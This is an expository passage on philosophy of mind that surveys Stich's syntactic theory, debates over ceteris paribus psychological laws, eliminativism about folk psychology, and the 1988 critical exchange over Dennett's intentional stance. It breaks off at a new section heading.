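Stich called his alternative the syntactic theory of mind, and he divided the psychologist's task into three parts. First, she describes a set of formulas and their grammar, as a logician would. Second, she supposes that each person has brain states that help produce behaviour, and that each kind of state corresponds to one of the formulas. Third, she uses the relations between formulas to state laws about how the brain states affect one another, what causes them and what behaviour they lead to.

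A brain state corresponds to a formula such as A → B because of how it interacts with other states. It does not have to look like the formula, and different kinds of brain state can correspond to the same formula in different people.

Devitt gives a typical law about inference, that someone who believes a conditional and its antecedent tends to infer its consequent. We can write it in terms of content or in terms of syntax:

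- Content: for any person S and any propositions *p* and *q*, if S believes that *p* and believes that if *p* then *q*, then S will tend to come to believe that *q*.
- Syntax: for any person S and any formulas A and B, if S has belief-like states corresponding to A and to A → B, then S will tend to acquire a belief-like state corresponding to B.

In the syntactic version, "belief-like" describes only the states' general causal role. A psychologist can apply the law without knowing what A and B mean, or whether they mean anything.

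This helps with Mrs T. We can't apply the content version until we decide whether she believes that McKinley was assassinated, and the answer seems to vary. For the syntactic version, we need to know only that she has a state corresponding to A and acquires another corresponding to A → B when the experimenter explains the buttons. We can then predict that she will conclude that she should press the red button.

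A psychologist also has to decide when states in two people correspond to the same formula. Stich distinguished two standards. The "skinny" standard requires only that the states interact with other inner states in much the same way. The "fat" standard also requires that they have much the same connections with stimuli and behaviour. Stich said he had always meant the fat standard but had not always made this clear.

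Both standards can separate states that have the same content. Some people make far more valid inferences and fewer invalid ones than others. We usually say they can all have the same beliefs, even though their inner states interact differently. Stich concluded that a psychologist who classified these states by content would be unable to state many of the true laws about them.

### Can Fodor have it both ways?

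Stich thought Fodor should have reached the same conclusion. Fodor accepted the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental processes respond only to the form of representations. But he also thought the laws of psychology describe mental states by their content. Stich asked how both could be true, since content seems to have no place in those laws if it makes no difference to which processes occur.

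Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, thinks there was good reason to be puzzled, but says that almost nobody except Stich was. Fodor replied impatiently in *Psychosemantics* that Stich had "missed a distinction" between a law and the mechanism that implements it. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but we explain how this happens in terms of genes, not height. Similarly, there can be a law that people who believe one thing tend to infer another, even though the mechanism behind the inference responds only to the form of symbols.

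The comparison shows that Fodor's two claims are consistent, but not that there are any laws about content. We can measure people's height without knowing anything about their genes, whereas Stich doubted that we have any stable way to classify states by content.

Devitt objects that anyone could defend a discredited folk theory by claiming that it is true at a different level. He allows this defence only if the folk theory explains something that the scientific theory does not, and the things it describes depend in a suitable way on those that the scientific theory describes. The dependence can be reduction, as with water and H<sub>2</sub>O, or implementation, as with pain and brain states. In Devitt's view, Fodor's laws about content meet neither condition.

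Fodor gave a reason to think that laws about content could meet the first condition. In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, Fodor suggested that different computations may produce similar psychological effects. A law about content could then cover many cases that have no syntax in common. The second condition is harder to meet if the laws are about broad content. The two Oscars' thoughts about water have the same form but different broad contents, so form alone cannot determine those contents.

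Devitt also thinks that participants in the dispute confuse two meanings of "formal". In the ordinary sense, an object's formal properties are physical ones, such as the shape of a letter or the pattern of switches in a computer. In the other sense, they are syntactic properties, such as being a noun, which depend on an expression's relations to others in the same language. A written sentence and a spoken one can have the same syntax but different physical forms. The claim that physical forms implement mental processes is not very radical. Stich made the radical claim that the laws of psychology mention only syntax.

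On Devitt's definition, a symbol's syntax does not include its relations to anything outside the system of representations. The law about inferring the consequent of a conditional fits this definition, but a law about which sights give people a certain belief, or what that belief leads them to do, does not. Stich's "fat syntax" includes such connections with stimuli and behaviour, so by this definition it is not purely syntactic.

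Devitt concludes that Fodor should keep the laws of folk psychology and can keep part of the computational theory, but not by separating levels.

### What a syntactic psychologist might miss

In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, Egan (1989) rejected Stich's claim that syntactic theories can capture generalisations that content-based theories cannot. She also thought syntactic theories seem unable to explain many behavioural regularities that content-based theories explain easily.

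Suppose a hotel catches fire. An English guest hears someone shout "Fire!", a French guest hears "Au feu!", and a deaf guest smells smoke. All three leave, and we can explain this by saying that each believes the hotel is on fire and wants to be safe. By the fat standard, their inner states differ in syntactic type, because different stimuli would produce them. Stich could explain why each guest left, but he would need a separate explanation for each one.

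He could use the skinny standard, by which the guests' states might all count as the same. But two states could then match and still lead to different behaviour, so he could not be sure that other people with the same state would leave. Or he could count the states as the same because they are alike in the ways that matter here, but then he would be deciding case by case which similarities matter, as he thinks we do when we report beliefs.

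Aydede makes a more general objection of this kind. He argues that Stich's theory has exactly the same structure as a functionalist theory of narrow content, except that it assigns formulas rather than contents to brain states. If it is hard to say when two people's states are similar enough in causal role to have the same content, it is just as hard to say when they are similar enough to have the same syntax. Stich's own wording supports this, since he required only that the patterns of interaction be "pretty much the same".

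Aydede also argues that psychologists could not begin to construct a syntactic theory without talking about content. This seems plausible, since an experimenter who wants to know which state corresponds to A will usually start by asking people what they think. But psychologists could still leave content out of the finished theory.

### Syntax without meaning

Stich accepted that the mind may contain something like a language, but one whose sentences mean nothing. Crane argues that the sentences of any language of thought must have meaning as well as syntax, so anyone who gives up content must also give up the inner language, as the Churchlands do.

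Fodor had described syntax as one way of not being semantic, and Crane points out that there are many others. The chemical properties of a brain state, for example, are neither semantic nor syntactic. Shape is not the same as syntax either. "Flying planes can be dangerous" has two grammatical structures, one about the activity of flying planes and the other about planes in flight, but the words look the same in both. So Stich needs a reason to describe brain states in terms of syntax and not just chemistry or shape.

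Fodor's reason for positing inner sentences came from content. Thoughts seem to have parts that recur in other thoughts. As Crane describes it, the language of thought hypothesis is that inner sentences with corresponding parts best explain this structure. If thoughts have no content, there is no such structure to explain. Crane also holds that logical consequence is best defined in terms of truth. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and we can't say this about formulas that are neither true nor false.

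Stich can reply that he has a different reason. He thinks we should ascribe syntax to brain states if their causal interactions match the relations between formulas. The formulas need not mean anything for this match to hold, just as we can describe how a machine manipulates strings of symbols without interpreting them. Perhaps "syntax" is then a misleading word for this, but psychologists could still use the formulas to state laws. Crane's argument is more damaging to the idea that these laws describe reasoning. A psychologist who used only syntax could predict that someone will go from A and A → B to B, but could not say that this is a better inference than going from B and A → B to A.

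### If folk psychology is false, are there no beliefs?

Stich's official conclusion in 1983 was about what scientists should do. He later insisted that if psychologists stopped using the notion of belief, it would not follow that there are no beliefs. Biologists can do without the category of weeds even though weeds exist. But in his 1983 book he also took seriously the possibility that beliefs do not exist, and many readers associated him with Churchland's eliminativism.

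Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, set out the four claims that eliminativists usually make:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory, folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. A mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs or desires.
4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

They observed that most of the debate had been about the second claim, and that arguments from the third to the fourth were "not easy to find". They thought the first claim was less clear than it looked. Philosophers had used "folk psychology" both for a body of information inside our heads that we use to predict one another, and for the theory implied by our everyday talk about the mind. In some senses of the term, folk psychology makes no claims, so it cannot be true or false. It might be more like instructions for tying a shoe, which can only work well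 or badly.

Even if folk psychology is a false theory, there may still be beliefs. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, held that the word "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from its place in a commonsense theory. The word could still refer to something that doesn't fit the theory, because people can be wrong about almost everything to do with a thing and still be talking about it. Ancient astronomers, for example, thought the stars were fixed to a turning sphere. There is no such sphere, but they were still talking about the stars.

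We seem to need an account of how words refer to decide whether beliefs are unreal, like the celestial sphere, or real but misdescribed, like the stars. If "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what we say about beliefs, and most of that is false, there are no beliefs. If it refers to whatever inner states people were in when they began using the word, beliefs may exist but be very unlike what we imagine. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich gave up hope that a theory of reference could settle the question.

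## Are there scientific laws of belief and desire?

Eliminativists claim that folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory. Churchland, quoted in Gall's *Commonsense Psychology* (2014), described the theory's subject as "the law-like relations holding among external circumstances, internal states, and overt behaviour". If there are no such relations, he is right that the theory is false.

Fodor also needed such laws, because his realism requires the generalisations of folk psychology to be largely true. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, asked why he should care whether there are laws about beliefs, since chairs and Picasso prints exist although no science has laws about them. They suggested that the explanations mattered more to Fodor than the beliefs. We still call some people phlegmatic, but nobody now explains their calm by an excess of phlegm. Without laws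 about beliefs, we might likewise keep the word "belief" but lose the explanations that appeal to beliefs.

### A law with an endless list of exceptions

A typical law of belief and desire is that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain act will bring it about, she will try to perform that act. This seems to explain why John went to the store for milk. But the law often fails, and no one can list all the exceptions. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) lists some of them. John may believe that going to the store would have a consequence he hates much more than he likes milk, or that he is incapable of getting there. He may get distracted, or suddenly have a severe brain haemorrhage.

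Philosophers therefore add the phrase "ceteris paribus", which is Latin for "other things being equal". In this law it means roughly that nothing interferes. The law is false without the phrase, but with it the law may have no content. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, compares the phrase to a blank. "Everything that is F and ____ is G" is not yet a statement. If we fill the blank by excluding all the exceptions, we get "All Fs are G, except those that are not", which is true whatever happens.

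### Fodor's river

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied that the same argument would refute geology. Geologists hold that a meandering river erodes its outside bank, but it won't if it freezes or dries up, or if someone builds a concrete wall along the bank. A philosopher could complain that the generalisation is either false or means only that the river erodes its outside bank unless it doesn't. But geologists clearly know something about rivers, so Fodor thought the complaint must be mistaken. He held that every science except basic physics has hedged laws, though he admitted that explaining how such laws manage to be informative would be "a long story".

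One of the Gifford Lectures explains Fodor's view with a different example from geology: other things being equal, rocks from one stratum lie below rocks from another. The lecturer adds that we can still use hedged laws like this to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and that scientists use them in explanations.

The comparison shows that a generalisation can be worth having despite its exceptions, but not that folk psychology's generalisations are as good as geology's, or that either deserve to be called laws. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) agree with Fodor that basic physics has strict laws and other sciences do not, but they conclude that admitting hedged laws at all is a bad idea. They accept that they must then explain how the other sciences achieve so much without laws.

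### Davidson on why the mental has no strict laws

Davidson distinguished rough generalisations that we can make more exact in their own vocabulary, as when a physicist adds a further force to a calculation, from those that we can make exact only by borrowing terms from another science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), he thought only physics was comprehensive enough to state all the exceptions in its own terms. The law about John is of the second kind. We can allow for hated consequences by mentioning more of his beliefs and desires, but we need terms from another science to allow for a brain haemorrhage, because it is neither a belief nor a desire.

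In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson added a reason that applies only to the mind. When we work out what someone believes, we have to find her reasonably rational, but physicists don't have to do this when they describe her brain. Suppose there were a strict law that anyone in a certain brain state believes it is raining. We might then have to ascribe this belief to a woman in that state even though she is hanging out her washing and saying that the day is dry. Davidson concluded that there could be no strict laws connecting mental states with physical ones.

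Davidson combined this with two other premises: mental events cause physical events, and wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers both. John's decision to go to the store causes his legs to move, so a strict law must cover the decision. Since there are no strict laws about decisions as such, the law must be physical, and the decision must also be a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism, "anomalous" meaning that the mental is not subject to strict laws.

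Fodor could accept that psychology has no strict laws, because he thought hedged laws, which hold only when other things are equal, were enough. Davidson also allowed that we rely on rough generalisations about one another. They disagreed about whether anything in psychology counts as a law. They also disagreed about whether the content of people's beliefs and desires depends on our finding those people rational, which Fodor and Lepore denied.

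### Completers

Fodor tried to use Davidson's point to give the hedge some content. If neurologists or physicists can explain the exceptions to a psychological law, they should also be able to say what has to be present for the law to hold.

Fodor had argued since 1974 that the categories of sciences like psychology cut across those of physics. Coins, banknotes and signed cheques have nothing interesting in common physically, but there can still be economic laws about money. Similarly, many different physical states could be the state of wanting milk and believing that the store has some. Fodor called these physical states realizers. A realizer may not be enough to cause the behaviour that the law predicts, and he called whatever else is needed a completer.

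Suppose R is the brain state that realizes John's belief and desire, and B is his trying to go to the store. Then C is a completer if:

1. R and C together are strictly sufficient for B.
2. R alone is not sufficient for B.
3. C alone is not sufficient for B.

C might include working nerves and the absence of a haemorrhage. The third condition ensures that John's belief and desire contribute to the result.

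On the simplest proposal, the hedged law is true if every realizer of the belief and desire has a completer. This is more informative than saying that people do what will get them what they want unless they don't. But Schiffer objected in *Mind* in 1991 that some realizer might never have a completer, as Fischer Servi explains in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (2005). For example, one person's desire for milk might take a physical form that can't get him to the store under any conditions. The law would then be false, even if it worked well for everyone else.

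Schiffer argues that replacing the hedge with a probability would not help, because different realizers would not all have the same chance of producing the action. A figure like Fodor and Lepore's 87 per cent could still be a true average for one group of people, but the average might differ for another.

Fodor answered in the same issue that wanting milk figures in many laws, not just the one about trying to get it. The man in our example may still look for milk in the fridge, be pleased when someone brings him a glass, and be disappointed when he finds the bottle empty. Fodor proposed that the law can still hold when a realizer has no completer for it, provided that the realizer has completers for many of the other laws about the same mental state. If it had completers for hardly any of them, it would not be a realizer of wanting milk.

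In 1992 Peter Mott gave a counterexample to Fodor's revised definition: the claim that, other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt. Probably no realizer of thirst has a completer for eating salt, but the definition still makes the claim true because the realizers have completers for other laws about thirst. Arnold Silverberg suggested also requiring that enough of the realizers have completers for the law in question.

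Fischer Servi thinks that Fodor did not need this repair, because he was explaining what makes a hedged law true, not which generalisations are laws, and the generalisation about salt was never a law. This saves Fodor's definition but makes it much less useful. We wanted to know whether folk psychology has any laws, and we can now apply the definition only after deciding that there are some.

### Kangaroos and conducting spheres

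Even with the repair, the definition allows absurd laws. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz's example is that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Neither looking to the right nor the presence of a kangaroo there is enough on its own for her to see one. But if a kangaroo is standing there in good light and she has normal eyesight, she will see it when she looks. Those conditions are a completer, so the definition counts the law as true, other things being equal. James Woodward showed that definitions like Fodor's also make it a law that charged particles accelerate at any rate you choose.

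In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried a different approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their comparison of the hedge to a cheque, a promise to explain every exception by a factor for which we have independent evidence. If John doesn't go to the store, we can't just say that something must have interfered, but we can say that he had a haemorrhage if a scan shows one.

Earman and Roberts (1999) replied that, on this account, it would be a law that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, we can explain this by its molecular structure, which we can examine independently. We can therefore always explain the exceptions, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Fischer Servi constructs a similar law that depressed people get cancer, since some physiological fact will explain why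 a particular depressed person doesn't.

We might exclude such laws by requiring that the interfering factor work only in combination with what the law mentions. A sphere's molecular structure would then no longer be an acceptable excuse, because it would prevent the sphere from conducting regardless of its shape. But a stroke can also stop people from acting regardless of what they want or believe, and we want strokes to count as acceptable excuses when psychological laws fail.

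### Hedged laws without completers

Completers were meant to turn a hedged law into a strict one, but several later philosophers doubted that a law must be strict to have definite content.

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws*, gives an example from chemistry. Compounds generally contain their elements in fixed proportions, but ruby and polyoxyethylene do not. In ruby, chromium atoms randomly replace some of the aluminium atoms, and polyoxyethylene molecules are chains of varying length. A chemist who knows these two exceptions can give good reasons for treating olivine like ruby and nylon like polyoxyethylene. So the "ceteris paribus" hedge has a definite meaning, although nobody has listed every exception. Lange contrasts this with someone who says she can run a four-minute mile, but after each failure adds a condition such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny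 Tuesdays in March". We soon realise that she has not committed herself to anything.

Folk psychology seems more like chemistry than like the runner example. Suppose John didn't go to the store. If he says he wanted milk but got distracted, we understand why. If he says he wanted milk but it was Tuesday, we ask what Tuesday has to do with it. We can tell good excuses from bad ones, even new ones, without a list of which excuses count.

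Strevens (2012) argues in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that a hedge limits a claim to cases in which nothing interferes with the underlying mechanism, and that scientists can make such a claim without knowing what would interfere. This account would suit Fodor, who thought that inner sentences were part of the mechanism that connects people's beliefs and desires with their actions. It fits less well with Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally, which act alike although they run different programs. If people differed as much as these robots do, there would be no single mechanism for the hedge to refer to.

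Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask whether changing one thing would change another. This answers Earman and Roberts's example, because rolling a lump of clay into a ball does not make it a better conductor. It also suggests how to test a hedged law. Suppose an experimenter randomly chooses half of a large group and tells them that a nearby shop is giving away milk. People who hate milk or are easily distracted should be about equally common in both halves. If many more people go to the shop from the half she told, the news made a difference, even if she can't say why some of that half stayed away.

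Mott doubted that experimenters could manipulate people's intentions in this way, because they can't be sure they have changed only the mental state they meant to. The announcement might make some people want milk as well as believe they can get it. This is a serious problem for a precise law about one belief, but it hardly threatens the rough claim that what people believe about a shop affects whether they go there.

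These accounts weaken the dilemma. A hedged law can be testable, and its exceptions recognisable, even if no strict law can replace it, so the failure of completers does not show that hedged laws are empty.

### Has folk psychology stagnated?

A theory can have testable laws and still be a bad theory. In his 1981 paper, Churchland argued that folk psychology explains far too little. It tells us almost nothing about mental illness, why we sleep, how we catch a ball on the run, or why people differ in intelligence. It is also little help with learning, which it describes as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes. Churchland pointed out that handling such attitudes is itself something a child has to learn. (Fodor would deny part of this, because he thought that the inner language was innate.)

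Churchland also argued that folk psychology had made no progress. People once explained the wind, the sea and the moon by attributing moods and intentions to them, but now explain only people and the higher animals this way. Even there, he thought, we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, the physical and biological sciences were merging into a single account of human beings, and he saw no sign that beliefs and desires would fit into it. He concluded that a theory with this record might be as wrong as alchemy.

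Terence Horgan and Woodward answered him in "Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay" (1985). They saw no reason why one theory should explain everything about the mind, so a theory of why people act need not also explain sleep. They added that cognitive psychologists had developed theories of some of the other phenomena by positing states much like beliefs. They also denied that folk psychology had stood still, arguing that people are now more willing to explain behavior by unconscious beliefs and motives.

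Their first point is convincing. Nobody rejects the geologists' generalisation about rivers because it doesn't explain earthquakes. But the point only shows that folk psychology may be true of a limited range of behaviour. It does not address Churchland's complaint that the theory fails to connect with neuroscience. Whether that complaint is correct depends on what neuroscientists eventually find.

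### Laws or norms?

Dennett avoided most of this dispute because he treated the generalisations of folk psychology as norms of rationality. If it is a *law* that people try to get what they want, John's staying at home is an exception, and the law needs a hedge. If it is a norm, John may simply have failed to act rationally, which leaves the norm intact.

The exceptions then fall into different groups. If John stays at home because going would have a consequence he hates, he is perfectly rational, and we only need to state the norm more carefully. If he gets distracted, he falls short of the norm, and we must take the design stance to explain why. If he has a haemorrhage, we must take the physical stance.

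This is a natural way to sort the exceptions, but we still need hedged generalisations. A norm specifies what John ought to do. To predict that he will do it, we also have to assume that he usually does what he ought to, other things being equal.

Schiffer reached a similar view for different reasons. As Fischer Servi reports, he thought that folk generalisations express what we expect of one another rather than state truths. He compared the generalisations of cognitive science with descriptions of a program, which works or doesn't but is neither true nor false. But, as Fischer Servi suggests, it is surely true or false that a particular brain runs a particular program, and such statements might serve as hedged laws.

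Others have questioned whether folk psychology consists of laws or norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith propose that it is a model, which we build from beliefs, desires and actions and adapt to different purposes. We can use a model just to make predictions, or take it to describe inner causes. If they are right, then even if folk psychology has no laws, that doesn't settle whether Fodor or Dennett was right about beliefs.

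Churchland had already considered the idea that folk psychology is a system of norms. He replied that its laws involve logical relations, but that this doesn't make them norms, just as involving arithmetic doesn't make the gas laws norms. We admire people whose thoughts follow logically from one another, but he thought this admiration was not part of the theory. He also denied that folk psychology describes an ideal thinker, since its laws describe people as only modestly rational.

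## What did Dennett's critics say in 1988, and how did he answer?

In 1988 Churchland and more than twenty other critics published objections to Dennett in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal customarily prints a long paper, or an author's summary of a book, with short commentaries from several fields and the author's reply. In *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett (1988) summarised his book in about ten pages and repeated that anything the intentional stance predicts and explains is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The commentators included philosophers, psychologists, researchers who studied wild monkeys, and the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell. Most had only a page or two. Dennett (1988) replied to them in twelve pages in *Science, Philosophy, and Interpretation*.

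The argument continued in 1993, when the journal published two late commentaries, by Jon Ringen and Bennett, with a short answer from Dennett. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replied to fourteen further essays, including one by Fred Dretske, who had also taken part in 1988.

### Is there room between Fodor and Churchland?

In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of the book, Johnson-Laird described Dennett as "perched precariously between eliminativists and mentalists". Mentalists, such as Fodor, think that beliefs are real inner states. Stich, in his commentary "Connectionism, Realism, and realism", denied that there was any position between the two.

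Stich began by conceding to Dennett that connectionism had weakened a good argument for realism, one that Stich thought Dennett could not have answered until recently. Folk psychology predicts behaviour well, and the only serious explanation anyone had offered was that people have sentence-like states in their heads. When scientists have only one plausible explanation of something, they usually accept it. Connectionists had now built networks that simulated some of the same behaviour without such sentences. Stich agreed with Dennett that it was too early to say whether these networks were good models of the mind, but the realists' explanation now had a rival.

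He then asked how cognitive science might turn out, and described three possible futures:

1. Theories that posit sentence-like representations prove to be the best. Beliefs are then inner states, roughly as Fodor thought.
2. Connectionist theories prove to be the best, but theories modelled on folk psychology reduce smoothly to them, as some theories in chemistry reduce to physics. Reducing something does not make it any less real, so Fodor is right again.
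3. Connectionist theories prove to be the best, and folk psychology does not reduce to them. Folk psychology is then wrong about what exists, and there are no beliefs or desires.

Dennett's milder realism fits none of these futures. Stich thought Dennett expected the third and should therefore be an eliminativist.

In his book, Dennett had given two reasons for not going that far. One was that we will have to keep talking about beliefs in court and in daily life until everyone else shares the eliminativists' view of the world. Stich answered that lawyers still call some events "acts of God", and that an atheist can use the phrase without believing in God. Dennett's other reason was that folk psychology has great predictive power, despite its flaws. Stich replied, citing Churchland's commentary, that discredited theories usually have some predictive power too, or nobody would have accepted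 them. Churchland had subtitled the commentary "Nailing folk psychology to its perch", alluding to the Monty Python sketch in which a shopkeeper has nailed a dead parrot to its perch to make it look alive.

These are good answers to the reasons Dennett gave. Navigators get excellent predictions from a turning sphere of stars that does not exist, so he needed to explain how beliefs differ from the sphere. But Stich's argument also has a gap, because the third future leads to eliminativism only if things exist just when our theory of them reduces to the best science. Weeds are a counterexample, as Stich himself later pointed out.

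Much also depends on whether folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that defences like Dennett's rely on denying that it is. If it isn't, folk psychology could be true even if the brain has no separate state for each belief. Egan preferred a defence without this denial, understandably, since we certainly seem to be describing a cause when we say that John went to the store because he believed it had milk.

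Bennett suggested a way for Dennett to give his critics less to attack. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he complained that Stich and Dretske had confused the question of whether sentences like "John believes that the store has milk" are really true with the question of whether there are such items as beliefs. We can do something for John's sake without there being any such things as sakes, and the noun "belief" might mislead us in the same way. Dennett could then say that in Stich's third future, John might truly believe that the store has milk although no science finds an item in him that is the belief. Dennett did not take up the suggestion when he answered Bennett. In *Real Patterns*, he replied to the charge that he had no middle position by trying to explain what makes a pattern in behaviour real.

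### Does content cause anything?

Dennett held that John truly believes the store has milk, and that this belief is an abstraction like a centre of gravity. If so, it is puzzling how the belief could get John out of his chair. Several commentators doubted the comparison. Alexander Rosenberg called his commentary "Will the argument for abstracta please stand up?", and Lycan, who took beliefs to be inner states, put "instrumentalism" in his title, although Dennett now thought that using the word had been a tactical error.

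Dretske wanted the *content* of a belief, not just the inner state that has it, to explain what the believer does. A state with content can cause something without its content explaining the effect. Lalor describes the worry that content might be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own. A brick breaks a window because of properties such as its weight, not because of where it came from. If beliefs are like that, John's inner state moves his legs because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it is about milk makes no difference.

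Dretske's solution, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, was that learning can make a state's content part of the explanation of behaviour. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs only when a light is on, and pressing a lever produces food only while the light is on. At first the state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. After enough rewards, the rat's brain changes so that the state causes the rat to press. The state gained this control because it indicated that the light was on. According to Dretske, it now has the function of indicating the light, and what it means helps to explain why the rat presses the lever. Because the state has this function, it can also misrepresent, as it would if a fault in the rat's eye triggered it in the dark.

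In his book, Dennett had argued at length for basing content on evolution rather than learning. In his 1993 reply to Ringen and Bennett, he also objected to Dretske's search, as he understood it, for a system whose behaviour is caused to follow meanings rather than merely happening to follow them. He denied that any such systems exist, "human or otherwise". He said there are only better and worse approximations to an ideal, just as no bearing is frictionless and no alarm is perfectly failsafe.

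This is a fair point, but Dretske's account doesn't seem to need perfection. The rat can miss the light, press at the wrong time or fail to learn for a week, and the state can still have come to control its lever pressing because of what the state indicated. Dennett would have to show that learning never works this way, or that when it does, the state's meaning adds nothing to an explanation in terms of rewards and nerve cells.

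David Kirsh's commentary, "Competence models are causal", points to another answer. Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, defines a competence model as one that describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem and leaves open which procedure carries it out. One such model might describe every chess program that looks no further than two moves ahead. These programs may share no code, yet they will all fall into traps that take longer than two moves to close, and we can explain why without reading their code. So an abstract description can still tell us about causes.

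If belief reports work like this, Dennett could say that Mary and the two robots who act like her have the same beliefs, and that these beliefs help to causally explain what all three do. But Clark points out that a competence model can specify far more than which answers a system gives. Block's machine gives all the right answers by looking them up, so it might not fit the model that fits Mary. Dennett would then have to accept that whether the machine had her beliefs depended on more than its behaviour, which he had refused to do.

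### A vending machine in Panama

John's shopping list is about milk only because he wrote it to remind himself to buy some. Philosophers say the list has derived intentionality, because it gets its meaning from John. If John's thoughts do not get their meaning from anything else, they have original intentionality. Searle had said that people have original intentionality and thermostats do not. In the eighth chapter of his book, Dennett tries to show that nobody has it, starting with the example of a very simple machine.

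An American vending machine accepts quarters and also a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa, because its detector cannot distinguish them. In the United States, we would say that the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. But suppose someone moves it to a bar in Panama, where it works for many years. It now seems to accept quarter-balboas correctly and to make a mistake when it accepts the occasional quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but according to Dennett, what counts as a mistake has changed because the owners want different coins.

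He then argued that people are in the same position. In another story from the chapter, you want to be alive in the twenty-fifth century, so you have your body put into hibernation inside a robot that will protect it. Nobody can foresee the dangers the robot will meet, so you have it designed to find its own energy, watch for threats and make its own plans. However clever it becomes, its purposes come from yours. Dennett asked why we should be different, since natural selection built us as machines for preserving our genes.

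The obvious difficulty is that a robot's owner has thoughts and wishes to pass on, but natural selection has none. Alvin Goldman gave his commentary the sceptical title "Derived intentionality?". Dennett agreed in 1993 that natural selection has no foresight. He could say this because he took talk about what "Mother Nature had in mind" to be another use of the intentional stance, justified by how well it makes sense of organisms. On this view, it is a mistake to look for something that has intentionality on its own account. But then "derived" no longer means what it did for the shopping list, which got its meaning from something that already had some.

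Bennett agreed with Dennett that an animal's beliefs are not facts about the animal alone, because they depend on how it does and would behave in various surroundings. But he pointed out that this does not make them derived from anything. He also found three faults with the vending machine:

- The owners' wishes can change while the machine stays in use. An animal's evolutionary past is over before the animal is born, so it could not turn what was correct for that animal into an error.
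- The machine does so little that we can simply deny that it makes errors. This would not commit us to denying that complicated animals do.
- The machine has no goal. A thermostat does something to change the temperature, but a vending machine does nothing to get coins.

Dennett conceded in 1993 that the machine was an even worse example of an intentional system than the thermostat, and said he had chosen it for that reason. Nobody would imagine that any deep fact, beyond what its users wanted, determined which coins it was wrong about. He challenged those who think there are deeper facts in more complicated cases to say what makes the difference. He did not answer Bennett's first point, that an owner's wishes and an evolutionary history are different kinds of fact.

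Bennett had already tried to meet the challenge. He imagined an animal that catches flies but sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark instead. It might think that each thing it catches is a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it might think only that each is something small and dark, and always be right. To decide which, Dennett would ask why natural selection favoured this behaviour, while Bennett would look at what else the animal does, which requires no knowledge of its ancestors. If it also gets flies in several other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

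Dennett replied that he did not dispute the details of Bennett's treatment of food-seeking, but that such considerations already follow from his own two rules, which are to assume that the animal is rational and to credit it with no more thought than its behaviour requires. He may well be right, but if those rules are enough to identify the animal's mistake, it is hard to see why anyone needs evolution to do so.

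Bennett did give evolution a role elsewhere. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food, and we now predict that it will dig for some. We need a reason to think that its past success was not a coincidence. The reason could be either that its ancestors survived because they had many mechanisms for getting food, or that the animal can learn which movements produce food. Dennett agreed, and could not see how this differed from what he had been saying.

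### Things that matter

Charles Taylor's commentary, "What really matters", made a more sweeping complaint about the third-person, materialist perspective of contemporary science, which Dennett had said at the start of his book that he would adopt. Taylor thought this perspective was designed to leave out the most important thing about minds, which is that things *matter* to people and animals in a way that nothing matters to a calculator or a word processor. His examples include beliefs, hopes (such as a skier's hope that the lift will run), toothache and butterflies in the stomach. He accused Dennett of interpreting away the difference between beings to whom things matter and everything else, and of not noticing that he had failed to explain it.

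Dennett usually responds to a sharp line of this kind by saying that closer inspection reveals only differences of degree. In 1993 he gave the example of engineers. Some are dull, stick to habit, and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, while others are brilliant at seeing the reasons for and against a proposal. Dennett asked how sensitive to reasons a system must be before it is a *real* intentional system, and thought there was no good answer.

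But this does not answer Taylor's complaint. A chess program may be far more sensitive to reasons than a mouse, at least in chess. Taylor's point would be that losing doesn't matter to the program, while being caught by the cat matters a great deal to the mouse. Ranking the two by cleverness would not capture that difference.

Dennett could reply better by asking how we know what matters to a mouse. We see it run from the cat, avoid places where it has been hurt, and go hungry to stay safe. These patterns lead us to take the intentional stance towards it, and a machine that showed all of them would be much harder to dismiss than a calculator. Taylor could answer that such behaviour is only evidence that things matter to the mouse, not what it is for them to matter. Fodor and Lepore drew the same distinction between the evidence that someone has a belief and the belief itself, and most of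 Dennett's critics disagree with him about it.

### A stance or a level?

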